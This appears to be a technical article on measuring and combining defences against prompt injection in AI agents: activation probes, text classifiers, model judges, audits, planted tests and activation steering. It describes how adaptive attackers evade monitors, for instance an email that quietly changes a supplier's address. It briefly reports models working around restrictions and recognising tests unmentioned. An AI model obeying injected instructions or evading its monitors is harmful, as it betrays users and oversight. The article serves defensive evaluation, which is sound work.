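Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed model and probe give nearly the same score to the same email, so 15 copies would probably all fail or all succeed, and the chance of evading the monitor would stay close to 5%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 54%. The formula also covers only evasion. If the agent obeyed one in ten of the emails that got past the monitor, the chance of a successful attack would be 0.5% per attempt and about 7% over 15 attempts.

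Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. An attacker with a 5% chance of evading the monitor on each attempt would set off an average of 19 alarms before getting through. Suppose the company confirms each alarm with a second check and blocks the sender after the first one. The attacker then has to succeed on the first attempt, so the chance of ever getting through falls from 54% to 5%. If the company waits for three confirmed alarms, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

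Several alarms from one sender are also stronger evidence than a single alarm. If the monitor falsely flags 1% of harmless emails, a harmless sender of 15 emails has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of setting off three or more alarms. This again assumes that false alarms are independent, which wouldn't be true for a series of similar newsletters, so the company still needs the second check.

Attackers can avoid this kind of exposure by using many addresses or by sending one email to each of many companies. No single company would then see a pattern, but a provider that runs the monitor for all of them could. Neither the companies nor the provider would see attempts that an attacker makes in private with copies of the model and the probe.

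### Retraining on attacks that got through

The obvious response to attacks that evade the probe is to label them and retrain the probe. There is little direct evidence of how much this helps injection probes, but retraining on similar data improved TaskTracker, and Kale and Vishwanath's matched negatives mainly reduced false alarms on inputs of the same type.

A retrained probe will therefore probably catch more attacks like the ones added to its training data, which helps against attackers who copy known methods. That improvement is little evidence of how the probe will perform against someone who adapts to the new version, because the new version has weaknesses of its own. Even with nobody trying to fool it, the probe that Kale and Vishwanath improved falsely flagged between 4% and 27% of injection-free conversations, depending on the model, at the default threshold in familiar applications.

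Suppose that retraining cuts the chance of evasion from 5% to 1% per attempt, even for an attacker who adapts. Over 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 54% to 14%, but over 75 attempts it rises back to 53%. The attacker therefore needs about five times as many attempts, which matters a great deal if the defender can see them and very little if the attacker makes them in private.

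Retraining can make the monitor worse in other ways. New training examples can shift all the scores, so the old threshold may flag a different share of harmless emails. The developer has to set the threshold again and retest the probe on older attacks as well as the new ones.

### Combining different signals

A countermeasure that works on one measurement may leave another unchanged. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reviews two experiments in which mental countermeasures made skin conductance less useful but did not affect a measure of breathing. In *The effect of mental countermeasures*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result for brain signals, where training made one less accurate while another still had an AUROC of 0.86.

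*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* similarly reports that injection attacks designed to evade a probe barely affected a separate text classifier, although that classifier was much less accurate to begin with. The attacks were not aimed at the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the pair would withstand an attacker who targeted both.

The gain from a second detector depends on how the software combines the alarms. In the next table, each detector misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs, and all errors and attempts are independent.

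| Rule for acting | Attacks that get through | At least one success in 15 attempts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector only | 5% | 54% | 1% |
| Both detectors must raise an alarm | 9.75% | 79% | 0.01% |
| Either alarm is enough | 0.25% | 4% | 1.99% |

A cascade that acts only when both stages raise an alarm produces few false alarms, but an attacker needs to evade only one stage. Acting on an alarm from either stage forces the attacker to evade both, but nearly doubles the false alarms. A developer can use both rules for different responses. For example, the software could hold a risky action for a closer look if either stage raises an alarm, and block an email only if both do.

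Attackers also can't easily evade a check on the agent's proposed action by rewording an email, because an attack meant to steal a contract still has to make the agent send the contract somewhere.

### What a fair test must report

Suppose detector A misses 2% of attacks and detector B misses 30%. A was tested against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and had one attempt per scenario, and its threshold flagged 5% of harmless inputs. B was tested against an attacker who had a complete copy of the detector and 1,000 attempts, and its threshold flagged 0.1% of harmless inputs. B could easily be the better monitor, but a reader who saw only the miss rates would choose A.

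Researchers who report a test have to state what the attacker could see: the model, the probe, the probe's scores, only whether the attack worked, or nothing. Many developers will need results for at least two of these levels of access, one that matches their own product and one for an attacker with a complete copy of the system.

An evaluation also has to give the number of attempts per scenario, including any the attacker made in private practice. Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, allowed 100. A miss rate from single attempts doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed, and estimating that by assuming the attempts are independent is only a rough substitute for measuring it.

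Any detector can catch more adapted attacks if its developer lowers the threshold, but it will also flag more harmless traffic. For a fair comparison, the developer should set the threshold on harmless traffic before the attack begins and use the same false-positive rate for every version. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* does this at a rate of 5%, but a test for live use needs a much lower rate.

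Evaluations should report results for fixed and adaptive attacks separately. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), which covers training the model itself instead of a detector, gives separate results for fixed attacks, attacks optimised against the defended model, and ordinary tasks, and treats the adaptive result as the main one. For a monitor, the adaptive result should be the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt both evaded the monitor and made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

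## What do monitors running in real products show?

Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes in many of its products and has published tests of how much they reduce successful attacks. The attacks were staged, so the tests don't show how well the probes work against real attacks on customers. Anthropic hasn't published the probes' false-positive rate or said whether they read activations.

### The probe in Claude Code

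Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described a mode that replaces most of these requests with automated checks. Auto mode has since become the default.

A probe scans each tool output, such as a file or a web page, before it enters the agent's context. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. A separate classifier, itself a language model, then judges the agent's riskier proposed actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs, which an attacker could use to address it, or the agent's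 explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action.

Anthropic reported error rates only for the action classifier, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons at length about anything the first flags.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
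| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also cleared some dangerous actions. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

These rates don't apply to the probe, which runs on different text and detects something else. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overstepping by the agent rather than injections. An agent oversteps if, for example, it deletes shared code after a vague request to clean up.

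Anthropic's description also leaves unclear what the probe takes as input. It would fit an ordinary text classifier or a detector like PIShield, which can use the activations of a separate model. If the scan really happens before the text enters the agent's context, the probe can't use the agent's own activations on that text, because they don't exist yet. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic says only that the probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, which would also allow a probe on the agent's own activations. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the word "probe" for a classifier of activations, so these may well be activation monitors, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

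### Coding attacks with and without the probes

The Fable 5.1 system card gives attack success rates with the probes on and off. For coding tasks, Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models. The company later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

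| Model | Original attacker, probes off | Original attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by 80% on Opus 5 but by only 19% on Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The probe for Sonnet 5 may be worse, or the few attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be harder for any probe to detect.

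Even with the probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and in all 40 on Opus 5. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because real attackers usually can't practise on their target, and every attempt risks detection. But Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't say whether those models' probes were on during the training. The figures therefore don't show how well the probes would resist an attacker trained to evade them.

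Attack success rates also don't give the probe's detection rate directly, because an agent can ignore a warning. If s₀ is the success rate without probes and s₁ the rate with them, then

s₁ / s₀ = (1 − d) + d × r

Here d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the probe flags, and r is the share of those flagged attacks that succeed anyway. For Fable 5.1 against the stronger attacker, the ratio is 12.80/56.87, or about 0.23. If the agent always heeded the warning, r would be 0 and d would be 77%. If the probe flagged every attack, d would be 100% and r would be 23%. The detection rate on these attacks is therefore between 77% and 100%, assuming the attacks in the two runs were equally strong and a warning never helps an attacker. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a range of 19% to 100%.

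A probe that flagged every tool output could produce the same reduction in attacks. Without a false-positive rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how selective its probes are or estimate what share of their alarms are real.

The results for Fable 5.1 also mostly describe Opus 4.8, an older model that answers instead when Anthropic's safeguards suspect that a request involves hacking. With the original attacker and the probes off, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.8 in an earlier Shade test, 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them, are accordingly close to those for Fable 5.1. A product that switches models like this would need a separate activation probe for each model that might answer.

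### Screens and browsers

The probes made less difference when agents operated a computer through its screen. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. On Fable 5.1, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded whether the probes were on or off. On Fable 5, the probes reduced the success rate from 2.50% to 1.93%. The largest reduction was on Sonnet 5 without reasoning, from 4.86% to 1.04%.

Opus 4.6, an older model, had done much worse over repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that by the 200th attempt, attackers had breached it in a graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so both are probably based on very few scenarios.

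Anthropic also runs classifiers that check screenshots for injections when an agent uses a screen. If they find one, they steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation. This protects only users who read the question. People approved 93% of permission requests in Claude Code, so a confirmation step might stop few attacks there.

Anthropic's browser test had 110 environments and ten attempts at each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one of 1,100 attempts succeeded on Fable 5. Without safeguards, attack success rates ranged from 0.28% on Sonnet 5 to 6.04% on Fable 5. Auto mode includes both the probe and the action classifier, and Anthropic did not test them separately here, so the probe's share of the improvement is unknown. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, and hiding tool outputs from the classifier does make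 shared mistakes less likely. But an injection subtle enough to pass the probe could still get past both if it asks for something close to the user's own request.

The browser attacks were also a fixed set, which Anthropic had developed against Opus 4.7 and reused without adapting them to auto mode. A score of zero may not last when the attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios. On the newer set of 110, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.09% of the time without safeguards. The earlier test may have had safeguards on, which would make the two results consistent.

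### Other companies' disclosures

Other developers publish less detail. VentureBeat noted that, unlike Anthropic, they don't report injection results separately for coding, browsers and other settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's defences as hardened system prompts, a technique called spotlighting that marks untrusted text, a detection service called Prompt Shields, and FIDES, which restricts where information can flow inside an agent system. It also mentions Google's automated systems for detecting and responding to threats in real time. None of these descriptions refers to a model's activations. Google's published probes for Gemini do read activations, but they are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks rather than prompt injection.

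### How confessions hid the polygraph's errors

A company with full access to its own records may still not know how accurate its monitor is, because those records can omit the monitor's errors. Polygraph field studies had this problem. They often checked results against confessions that the test itself had helped to produce, so cases where the test was wrong could go uncounted.

Suppose police test 100 guilty suspects with a polygraph that is no better than tossing a coin. Fifty fail, the examiners question them hard, and 20 confess. The 50 who pass go home without further questioning. A researcher who accepts only confessions as proof of guilt will find 20 guilty suspects in the files, all of whom failed the test, and will conclude that the polygraph catches every liar.

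Field studies can miss errors on innocent people in the same way. If an innocent suspect fails the test, the police may stop looking for anyone else. The real culprit then never confesses, nothing proves the suspect innocent, and the researcher leaves the case out. Iacono made this criticism in 1991.

### A log with no misses

A company that reviews only its monitor's alarms cannot tell how many attacks the monitor misses. Suppose 100 emails with injections reach an agent and the monitor flags 60. Analysts review the alarms and correctly confirm all 60 attacks. Nobody reviews the other 40 emails, so the log contains only detected attacks, and the apparent detection rate is 100%. It would still be 100% if the monitor had flagged only 20.

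Analysts can calculate precision from the log because they see every alarm, real or false. They can also estimate the false-positive rate well, since nearly all unflagged traffic is harmless. A company could therefore measure its false alarms accurately without knowing how many attacks it misses.

Counting only the attacks that caused harm underestimates the monitor's detection rate if its warnings help the agent resist injections. Suppose the monitor flags 60 of 100 injections. The agent obeys 5% of the flagged ones, because the warning usually works, and 50% of the 40 that the monitor missed. The flagged attacks cause 3 incidents and the missed attacks cause 20. If the company discovers all 23 incidents and checks which ones the monitor flagged, it will find only 3, or 13%, even though the monitor flagged 60% of the attacks.

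| Attacks the company counts | Number counted | Flagged | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alarms | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Attacks that caused harm | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Confirmed alarms and attacks that caused harm | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| All attacks, which the company can't see | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Combining the two records gets closer to the truth but still leaves out the 20 missed attacks that did no harm. In practice, the company would also fail to notice some of the harmful ones, because leaking a file leaves the original in place.

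Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions has a milder form of this problem. The actions come from sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them later. Because people, not the classifier under test, chose these cases, the set includes some that the classifier missed. But it leaves out dangerous actions that an employee approved without thinking and nobody noticed afterwards. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions as people do, its true miss rate is higher than the 17% measured on this set.

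Figures from live monitoring need the same caution. Anthropic reports that an automated pipeline found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions in internal use. The true rate may be higher, because the pipeline can miss cases. Anthropic also acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own alignment tests, caught several recent incidents of its models misbehaving. These cases didn't involve injections, but they show why a developer needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on its own detector.

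### Random audits of unflagged traffic

The most direct way to find missed attacks is to review a random sample of the outputs the monitor did not flag. When attacks are rare, the sample has to be large. Suppose a million tool outputs include 100 attacks, and the monitor misses 40 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless outputs. The roughly 990,000 unflagged outputs then contain one attack in about 25,000. Someone who reviews 1,000 of them has a 96% chance of finding no attacks.

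The next table shows what a company with 60 confirmed alarms could conclude if an audit found no missed attacks. It uses the rule that if an event occurs in none of n cases, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

| Unflagged outputs reviewed | Most missed attacks the result allows | Lowest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,970 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 67% |

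A language model that takes one second per output could review 100,000 outputs in about 28 hours, and people would then need to examine only those it flagged. But the audit will miss any attack that both the monitor and the reviewing model overlook, so the reviewing model should be given more information than the monitor had, including the user's request and everything the agent did afterward. Customers may object to anyone reading their email, so a provider may have to limit audits to traffic from its own staff or from customers who agree.

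An audit needs fewer reviews if it samples some outputs more heavily than others. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed attacks are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs. The company reviews all 10,000 and finds the 30. It then reviews one in ten of the remaining 980,000, finds one attack, and counts it as ten. This gives an estimate of 30 + 10 = 40 missed attacks from 108,000 reviews instead of 990,000. The estimate for the lower-scoring outputs is rough, since the sample could easily have contained no attacks or two. The company still has to sample them, because an attacker who has learned to evade the probe will produce text that scores well below the threshold.

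### Planted tests

A company can also plant its own injections in live traffic. It might send emails to mailboxes it controls, with instructions to forward a dummy file to another address it controls, and count how many of the emails the monitor flags. Because the company knows where every planted injection is, it doesn't need to search for misses. If the monitor flags 120 of 200, the detection rate on such attacks is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. Finding 200 attacks through random audits would take millions of reviews.

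That rate applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If the company writes the planted attacks from the same templates it used to train the probe, the measured rate will be too high. New people should write new attacks regularly, and developers should keep some of them out of later training. Paying outsiders to find successful attacks brings in ideas the company's own staff would not have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists a live bug bounty that does this across several kinds of product. A bounty is a good way to find attacks the probe misses, but it can't give a detection rate unless participants also report their failed attempts.

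Planted attacks also need to look real to the model. Anthropic analysed the underlying model's activations and found signs that it sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. If an agent represents a planted email as part of a test, its activations may differ from those a real attack would produce, and a probe could score the two differently. This is less of a concern for a detector that reads only the text.

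### Recalibration after every update

An activation probe has to be retrained when its model changes, which can happen several times a year. The system card for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, with Opus 5 released in between. Developers should keep the text of their labelled attacks and matched harmless cases, not just the recorded activations, so that they can run it through each new model and train a new probe on the new activations.

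The developer can first reset the threshold using recent harmless traffic from each product, then run the new probe on live traffic without letting it act, as Anthropic did with its classifiers for weapons requests. The developer can also repeat the planted tests after the reset.

Smaller changes can matter too. Gray Swan found that some of its published results for Claude models "without thinking" came from runs in which the models had been reasoning. A change in the default settings had switched reasoning on, and the test software had not switched it off. A similar change in a product could alter the activations that a probe reads while the text and the model's name stay the same.

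A sudden change in the number of alarms is a useful warning, but its cause can be unclear. If a monitor drops from 10,000 alarms per million outputs to 2,000 after an update, the new probe may have fewer false positives, or it may have stopped detecting attacks. The developer can find out which by testing the monitor on planted injections. If it still flags 120 of 200, the drop is probably an improvement. If it flags only 60, the developer should restore the previous model and probe together, or rely on another safeguard until the new probe works.

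## What does reading activations add to other defences?

A test can do better than chance and still add nothing to what its users already know. Psychologists call what a test adds its incremental validity. A polygraph examiner, for example, has usually read the case file and interviewed the suspect before looking at the chart. If the verdict would have been the same without the chart, the polygraph contributed nothing, even if the verdict is right. The National Research Council proposed an experiment that would have measured this contribution by secretly replacing some examinees' readings with another person's.

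Besides monitoring activations, a company can scan the text itself, choose a model that resists injections, and restrict what the agent can reach. An activation monitor is worth having only if it stops attacks that these measures let through, or provides the same protection at lower cost.

Suppose a text classifier catches 80 of 100 attacks, and so does a probe. If they catch the same 80, the probe adds nothing. If their errors are independent, it catches 16 of the 20 that the classifier missed. The gain is

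added detection = (1 − d) × m

Here d is the classifier's detection rate and m is the share of its missed attacks that the probe flags. Using both detectors produces more false alarms than using the classifier alone, so a fair comparison lowers the classifier's threshold until it produces as many false alarms as the pair. If the classifier alone would then catch 90 attacks, the probe adds 6 detections rather than 16.

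### Probes and text classifiers on the same data

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* compared a probe with a small text classifier from ProtectAI, using harmless texts that are easy to mistake for attacks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 and the classifier 0.709. With both thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless texts, the probe caught every plain injection and the classifier caught 62.5%. When the researchers optimised injections to evade the probe, it caught 47.5% and the classifier caught 60%.

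But ProtectAI's classifier is easy to beat. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested fifteen text detectors and two language-model judges on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It also tested them on BIPIA, an older collection of injections in emails, tables and programming answers. The table shows the share of injections that some of the detectors and judges caught when their thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless inputs.

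| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, from Meta (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A probe that beats ProtectAI's classifier may therefore add little to Prompt Guard 2 or Horizon-Labs. The rankings also change between benchmarks, apparently because each detector works best on inputs like its training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. So text classifiers, like probes, suffer from distribution shift, and either kind of detector can win a comparison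 because its training data resembles the test.

This advantage shrank when Fomin tested the probe on datasets left out of its training. A later ProtectAI classifier caught only 8% of the indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. A Deepset classifier caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, so neither would be useful on that data. But text-based detectors can be improved too. Kale and Vishwanath found that their matched negatives also helped a filter that reads only the text.

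Mark Russinovich of Microsoft made a more practical comparison in *CounterSteer* (2026), running several defences on the same 180 AgentDojo cases. Three of them, including Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, were text classifiers that delete any tool output they flag. Another, AGRI, uses a probe to decide when to insert a warning into the agent's reasoning, and appears to be the method of Dong and colleagues. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded, and the number of ordinary tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed without a defence.

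| Defence | gpt-oss-20b: attacks succeeded | gpt-oss-20b: tasks completed | Qwen3-30B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3-30B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% | 100% | 22.8% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 0.6% | 62.7% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

On Qwen3-30B, AGRI let through fewer than half as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2 and lost no ordinary tasks. On gpt-oss-20b, it also stopped more attacks but lost 22% of ordinary tasks. These results don't isolate the value of the activations because they compare whole defences, and warning about flagged text has a different effect from deleting it. Dong and colleagues developed their probes on AgentDojo, which may also have helped AGRI here.

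None of these tests measured m, the share of the text classifier's misses that the probe would catch. The closest evidence is about harmful content. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and that their errors were uncorrelated with the classifiers'. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a text classifier missed different attempts to get help with weapons. If the same is true of injections, a probe could add a good deal to an equally accurate text classifier.

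### Language-model judges

A judge is a language model that is given a suspicious text and asked, for example, whether it tries to make an assistant do something its user didn't request. Fomin's probe did better than the best practical version of one judge, catching 68.2% of indirect injections compared with the judge's 46.0% when both flagged 3.5% of harmless texts. The wording of the judge's prompt mattered even more. Across four versions of the prompt, the judge's detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

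Newer and larger models make better judges but still raise many false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except for an injection in one of them. Most of the injections came from real websites that a browser agent from the company Perplexity had visited. On the HTML versions of 18,350 test pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of attacks but flagged 14.3% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of harmless pages but caught about 80% of attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify at least a quarter of the pages.

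Chen and colleagues trained a text classifier with 0.8 billion parameters on other pairs from the collection, and it beat all of these models. It caught about 98% of attacks and flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, though its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown. The classifier was trained on thousands of similar pairs, while the judges had only a prompt. By contrast, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose judges did better than small classifiers on another set of prompt attacks.

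Chen and colleagues' results set a higher standard for probes, although their study did not test one. A developer with enough labelled pairs to train a good probe could train a text classifier on the same pairs.

| Detector | Access needed | Added delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the agent's model | The model's activations | Very small | Almost nothing |
| Small text classifier | The text | One run of a small model | About $0.18 per 1,000 pages |
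| Language-model judge | The text, and often the user's request | About 1 to 1.5 seconds | $19 to $181 per 1,000 pages |

The costs for the last two rows come from Chen and colleagues, and the judge's price range covers only leading models. At these rates, scanning a million pages would cost about $180 with the small classifier and at least $19,000 with a judge. Low cost is therefore a strong reason to run a probe before a judge, but only a weak one to prefer a probe to a small classifier. A business that rents its model can run the classifier without the provider's help.

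### Models that are harder to hijack

Developers also train models to ignore injections, which protects users without raising an alarm. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Opus 4.7, these rates were about 0.1% and 5% to 6% on what appears to be the same benchmark.

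A harder benchmark replaced it in 2026, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks according to TechFeed. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

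PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests more recent models by adding attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that models are still vulnerable. The table gives the share of cases in which an attack succeeded within five attempts.

| Model | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
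| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The margins of error are about four percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, so their ranking is uncertain. A model's results can also differ widely between benchmarks. On one, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts, and on the other, 10.0% succeeded within five.

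A monitor prevents fewer hijackings when the model itself resists more attacks. Suppose again that a million tool outputs contain 100 attacks, and that the monitor catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless outputs. If the agent would obey 3.1% of the attacks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on single attempts, the monitor prevents about three hijackings and raises about 3,400 false alarms for each one prevented. If the agent would obey only 0.2%, as Opus 5 did, the same monitor prevents 0.19 hijackings, about a fifteenth as many, and raises about 53,000 false alarms for each one prevented.

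Results for Anthropic's browser agent show the same effect. Anthropic reports that without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.70% on Opus 5 when the models reasoned before acting. The Decoder notes that adding safeguards to Opus 5 reduced the rate to zero, but they could have lowered it by at most 3.7 percentage points.

The attacks that remain could also be harder to detect. If training mainly teaches a model to reject obvious injections, the ones that still work will be subtler, and a monitor's detection rate on ordinary attacks will overstate how much protection it adds. Developers should therefore test a monitor on attacks that have succeeded against the model it will protect.

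These low rates depend on the attacker. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each task. It started with the original injection and used feedback from the agent to revise it after failures. This raised the success rate from 0.49% to 65.23% of tasks with GPT-5.5, and from 2.05% to 30.66% with Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded much less often when they had to change something, such as a file (7.90%), than when they only had to change the agent's answer (40.57%). Opus 5 also did badly against the stronger version of Shade in Anthropic's coding test.

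A separate detector may also catch injections that a model recognises but follows anyway. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models perform tasks on pages with injections and, separately, classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page when classifying it. This is partly because some models flag almost everything. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, flagged more than 60% of harmless pages. But Sonnet 5 flagged and still followed the injection on nearly 20% of pages, so training a model to recognise injections does not by itself make it resist them.

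### Steering the activations of every tool output

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, changes the activations instead of monitoring them. Russinovich assumes that when a model is about to follow an instruction in a tool output, the activations of that text move in a particular direction. To find the direction, he compares the model's average activations on injections it followed with those on injections it resisted. He then tests whether subtracting the direction makes the model follow fewer injections and adding it makes the model follow more.

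In use, the software applies the same change to every token of every tool output:

h′ = |h| × (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here h is the token's activation vector, |h| is its length, and d is the direction. The number σ sets the scale for a given layer, and α sets the strength. The division and multiplication restore the vector's original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, d = (0, 1) and ασ = 2, the subtraction gives (3, 2). Rescaling that to length 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8), so the part of the vector along d shrinks from 4 to about 2.8.

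CounterSteer has no threshold and does not decide whether an attack is present, so it has no false alarms and no detector to evade. The next table shows its main AgentDojo results on five models. These differ slightly from the results of separate runs that Russinovich used to compare defences.

| Model | Attacks succeeded without CounterSteer | With CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed, compared with no defence |
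|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

An attacker rewrote its injections against the defended agent over six rounds. On gpt-oss-20b, it succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% without a defence. Prompt Guard 2 gave almost no protection against this attacker. Even when Russinovich gave an attacker the exact direction and strength, only 2 of 52 attacks succeeded.

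CounterSteer's main drawback is that it also affects harmless outputs. On gpt-oss-20b, the agent completed 5.6% fewer ordinary tasks. A monitor that stopped the task at every alarm would cause the same loss with a false-positive rate of about 1.6% per output, since AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs. The loss is larger for some kinds of work. When Russinovich put test questions inside steered text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points and compliance with formatting instructions fell by 15.2, although scores on school mathematics problems didn't change. Random changes of the same size reduced ordinary task completion even more, so disturbing the activations at all probably causes much of the loss.

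CounterSteer only partly resists attacks that change a detail of a legitimate action. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a contract to a supplier, and an email says in a neutral tone that the supplier's address has changed. The agent still uses the right tool but sends the contract to the attacker. With 24 wordings to try for each case, an attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 18 cases of this kind, compared with 3 of 18 when the goal was to make the agent use a different tool. CounterSteer did reduce the success rate of individual attempts to change such details from 70.8% to 30.3%.

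These attacks are a problem for monitors too. Probes that read activations on the injected text predicted whether the model would adopt the false detail little better than chance (AUROC 0.527). Probes that read activations while the model wrote the detail into its tool call reached 0.82 to 0.90. A monitor that scores an email only when it arrives would therefore miss most of the information about whether such an attack will work.

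CounterSteer also requires access to the model's activations, so most businesses that rent a model cannot use it. A monitor is still useful to businesses that can, because CounterSteer doesn't record attempted attacks. But the monitor would have fewer successful attacks to catch, because CounterSteer prevents some of them.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argued that developers should limit an agent's access to files, credentials and the network before relying on training, classifiers and probes. Every detector misses some attacks, but an agent without access to a password cannot leak it even when an attack goes undetected.

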